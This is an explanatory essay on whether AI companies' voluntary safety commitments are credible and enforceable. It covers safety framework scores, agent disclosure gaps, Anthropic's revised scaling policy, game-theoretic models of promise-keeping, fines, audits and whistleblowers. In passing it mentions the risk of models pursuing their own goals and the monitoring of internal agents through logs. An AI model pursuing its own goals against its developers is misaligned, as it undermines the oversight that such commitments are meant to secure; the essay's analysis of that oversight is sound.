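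A company can also publish a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so a company can keep these commitments without taking the steps.

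### What developers disclose about their agents

These pledges mostly concern models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead covers 30 prominent agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025, including Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The researchers searched for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concerned safety. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

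Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. An agent's tools, memory and permissions can make it dangerous even if its model did well in tests. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight points.

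The agents that companies buy to run their business processes had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. A developer may have done testing that the entries don't show, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents themselves. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers provided substantive comments. A company that wants to know whether its supplier keeps a promise about agent safety will usually have to ask for the evidence in its contract.

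### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, was the first framework of this kind. It matched safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that does not include this commitment.

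Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved hard to judge. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

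Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the world might be less safe than if nobody had paused. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was never absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive duties. After some initial dismay, they concluded that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

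Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports a harsher view, held by many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely, that the company broke its commitments. The timing gives this view some support. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and that requirement. However, Anthropic had just voluntarily published a report on that risk for its newest model.

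Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to set public safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. The Seoul pledge, as quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did so at length. Even so, the episode gives people less reason to rely on one company's promise. The promise Anthropic withdrew had never forced it to pause, and Anthropic dropped it when the downsides of keeping it became clear.

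The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers' grades are therefore open to dispute, but anyone can check the reported changes by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

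Companies sometimes keep promises that cost them money. Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon because it refused a demand for unrestricted use of its model and kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

### Two companies and one promise

Suppose two companies sell purchasing agents, and both promise that their agents will not pay a new account until a person has checked it. The check slows the agents down, so a company that secretly drops it can win customers from the other. The table shows annual profits.

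| | Company B keeps the promise | Company B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps the promise** | A: $10 million; B: $10 million | A: $4 million; B: $14 million |
| **Company A breaks it** | A: $14 million; B: $4 million | A: $6 million; B: $6 million |

A earns $4 million more by breaking the promise if B keeps it, and $2 million more if B breaks it too. B is in the same position, so both break the promise and each earn $6 million, although both would have preferred $10 million.

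Restraint can also be stable without enforcement. Suppose customers dislike fraud enough that a company that breaks the promise alone earns $9 million rather than $14 million. Neither company then gains by breaking it first. But if A believes that B is about to break it, A does better by breaking it too ($6 million instead of $4 million). The companies therefore need only a good reason to trust each other, which a regular public audit might provide.

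In the original table, a conditional promise can help. Each company agrees to keep the check only as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise then earns an extra $4 million a year until its rival finds out, and $4 million a year less than before from then on. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next year's profit, and *T* the number of years before the rival finds out. Keeping the promise pays if

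δᵀ ≥ 0.5

If a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today, the promise holds when the rival detects a breach within three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) but not if detection takes four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Faster detection can therefore keep an agreement in place without fines.

The promise is also likely to fail if the companies care little about the future. A company that expects one new model to decide who wins the market will give little weight to what its rival does in three years. Promises about the most advanced models are therefore harder to sustain than promises about payments, where a furniture company, for example, expects to be in business for decades.

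Anthropic's current policy makes two conditional promises of this kind about models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which at least one competitor is careless and close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

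### A $1 million fine and a $40 million breach

A fine or another penalty can replace a rival's retaliation. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose an AI developer can earn an extra $40 million by releasing a model before completing the safety tests it promised in its published framework. In California, the fine for violating its own framework is at most $1 million, so the developer comes out at least $39 million ahead even if the state is certain to find out. If the chance of detection is only 25%, the fine would have to exceed $160 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

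The state might count several violations, but even if it detected every one, it would need more than 40. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

A fine works better when combined with other losses. Suppose customers would respond to the news by cancelling contracts worth $120 million in profit. With a $1 million fine and a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.25 × $121 million, or about $30 million, and the developer still profits from breaking the promise. Doubling the fine adds only $250,000 to the expected loss. Doubling the chance of detection raises it to about $60 million, and the developer does better by finishing the tests. Where the fine is small, spending on inspectors is likely to achieve more than raising the fine slightly.

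Quick detection also reduces the gain. If the developer earns its $40 million evenly over a year and has to withdraw the model after a month, it makes only $3.3 million. At a 25% chance of detection, a penalty of about $13 million would then be enough.

Managers also care about their reputations and about right and wrong, so some will keep promises they would break if they followed this formula. But a regulator cannot easily tell in advance which ones will.

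### From a promise to a penalty

An enforceable promise needs a term that others can observe, evidence of what happened, an independent person to check that evidence, and a consequence for breaking the promise. The promise about payments to new accounts is a good test because it is relevant to almost any company with a purchasing agent.

**A commitment needs a term that others can observe.** If a company promises "appropriate human oversight", nobody can show that it broke its word. The promise about new accounts is much clearer, because a named employee either checked the account before the payment or did not. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. Promises about actions are easier to check than promises about capabilities. Anthropic's trouble with its biological tests shows that even the company that made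 a promise about capabilities may be unable to tell whether the promise has come into force.

The best evidence that a company is keeping a commitment is a record it cannot edit, such as its bank's list of every account it has paid. Without such a record, even a sincere company may not know whether its limits are working. When journalists asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

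An auditor should be independent enough to report bad news. Anthropic's policy sets sensible conditions for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, their income should not depend entirely on AI companies, and they may publish their disagreements. But the policy requires such a review only in limited circumstances. A separate yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company has a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because developers often pay the testers.

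For payments, the company's ordinary accountants could do the job. Approval logs may show only that somebody clicked a button, so the accountants should choose new accounts at random from the bank's list and ask to see how the employee verified each one. If the company skipped the check for 2% of new accounts, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

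Enforcing a commitment requires someone with both the power to act and a reason to use it. For example, a hotel chain could write into its contract with a furniture company that it will suspend orders if the company fails an audit. It is best to agree on this in advance, because after a breach the hotel chain may be reluctant to suspend orders if it needs the chairs.

Weakness at any of these steps lowers the chance of a penalty. If evidence exists for 80% of breaches, the auditor finds half of those, and the customer acts on half of what the auditor finds, only 20% of breaches lead to a penalty. To deter a breach, the penalty then has to be more than five times the gain.

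### Which consequences would matter

| Consequence | Who can bring it about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | A customer or business partner | It usually has to prove a loss, and outsiders have no claim |
| Loss of platform access | The platform or model provider | It may lose revenue, and it will not suspend itself |
| Loss of insurance | The insurer | It matters only to companies that want the cover |
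| Action against false public claims | A consumer regulator or investors | Vague promises are hard to prove false |
| Audit findings | An independent auditor | They carry no penalty of their own |
| Whistleblower reports | An employee | The employee may fear retaliation |

Contract damages suit promises between businesses, but if the furniture company skips its checks and no fraud occurs, the hotel chain has lost nothing and can claim little or nothing. The right to end the contract is more useful, because the chain can use it without proving a loss.

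Losing platform access is probably the strongest consequence for an ordinary company, because it stops the agent at once. A few providers hold much of the power to cut off access. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. However, nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between providers, so a company that loses one may be able to switch to another the same day. A provider also has little reason to suspend a large customer for breaking a promise to someone else.

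An insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the company broke a condition of its policy. Companies that one fraudulent payment could ruin will take this seriously, but it does not affect a large company that can cover its own losses.

Regulators can punish a company for deceiving the public about a promise it made voluntarily. In 2014, the privacy certifier TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, a small sum, to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly checks. A company can protect itself by promising less. Anthropic describes its new safety goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one would hardly amount to deception. A company can also protect itself by announcing a weaker policy before acting on it.

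Audits and whistleblowers make violations more likely to be detected, and the other consequences depend on detection. Whistleblowers are especially valuable when the evidence never leaves the company. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, gives them a choice of people to report to, and forbids retaliation. It also requires the company to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice if the public version is misleading. But a written policy is not enough. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company.

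No single consequence in the table is likely to be enough to hold a developer of advanced models to its commitments. Nobody can suspend its access to its own model, and it can afford the fines. The greatest pressure would probably come from several large customers whose contracts all let them leave after the same failed audit.

### Open-weight models, foreign developers and internal agents

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it cannot take it back or see what people do with it. Its promises about how others use the model are therefore nearly worthless, and any testing it promises has to happen before the release. Mistral defended its approach by telling Axios that businesses using its models can build in the controls they need, which is true but leaves the promise to those businesses. This is acceptable for payments, because the bank's records show whether a company made the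 check, whichever model it used. It is much less acceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that person is unlikely to sign a commitment.

Foreign developers are harder to reach because a customer or regulator may have no practical way to sue them. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had published a framework. The problem extends beyond China, since five of the eight signatories that had not published one were from other countries. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the pledge. Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework for only one of the five Chinese agents in their index, though they warn that the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

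A bank or other large buyer can demand the same audit from every supplier, including foreign ones. This works for ordinary business agents, but it would not work for an agreement to limit the most advanced models, which needs every leading developer to take part. Anthropic's conditional promises have the same difficulty, because if a single competitor refuses inspection, Anthropic lacks the evidence it needs. Only governments could realistically arrange inspections in both the United States and China, given the rivalry between them.

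Agents that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. They have no outside customers to complain, and Staufer and colleagues included only publicly available products in their index. Yet these agents may have the widest access, especially inside AI companies, where they write code and help train new models. According to the Future of Life Institute, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it reported that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

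Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models when the company decides that they add significant risk. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. The logs would provide the right evidence, but the company would hold them. An outside auditor would need the right to choose which logs to read, on dates the company does not know in advance. METR's six-day visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can give outsiders this kind of access. But an occasional visit after a disaster does little to deter smaller breaches.

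### How to tell whether a commitment works

Evidence that a company is keeping a commitment is stronger when auditors who choose their own samples find a few breaches, the company corrects them, and the number falls the following year. A report of no breaches isn't enough by itself, because it may mean that nobody looked. The number of signatories doesn't show whether companies comply.

It would also help to compare companies that made a promise with similar companies that did not. Suppose the signatories skip the check for 10% of new accounts before they sign and 2% a year later, while other companies go from 10% to 8%. The promise would then account for about six of the signatories' eight percentage points of improvement. Careful companies may be more likely to sign, so even this comparison could overstate the promise's effect. A bank could solve that problem by introducing the requirement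 for a randomly chosen half of its business customers first, and for the rest a year later. It should compare the two groups' fraud losses as well as their approvals, because a hurried employee can approve a payment without checking anything.

Promises about advanced models are harder to study because so few companies make them. The most convincing evidence would come from a company that delayed a profitable model because of its promise and let outsiders see the test results and the dates of its decisions. OpenAI says that it paused work in September 2026 and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but outsiders would need those records to judge how long the pause lasted and how large the disadvantage was. The hardest test comes when a rival releases a stronger model without the promised safeguards. If a company keeps its promise for six months after that, its next promise will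 deserve considerably more trust.
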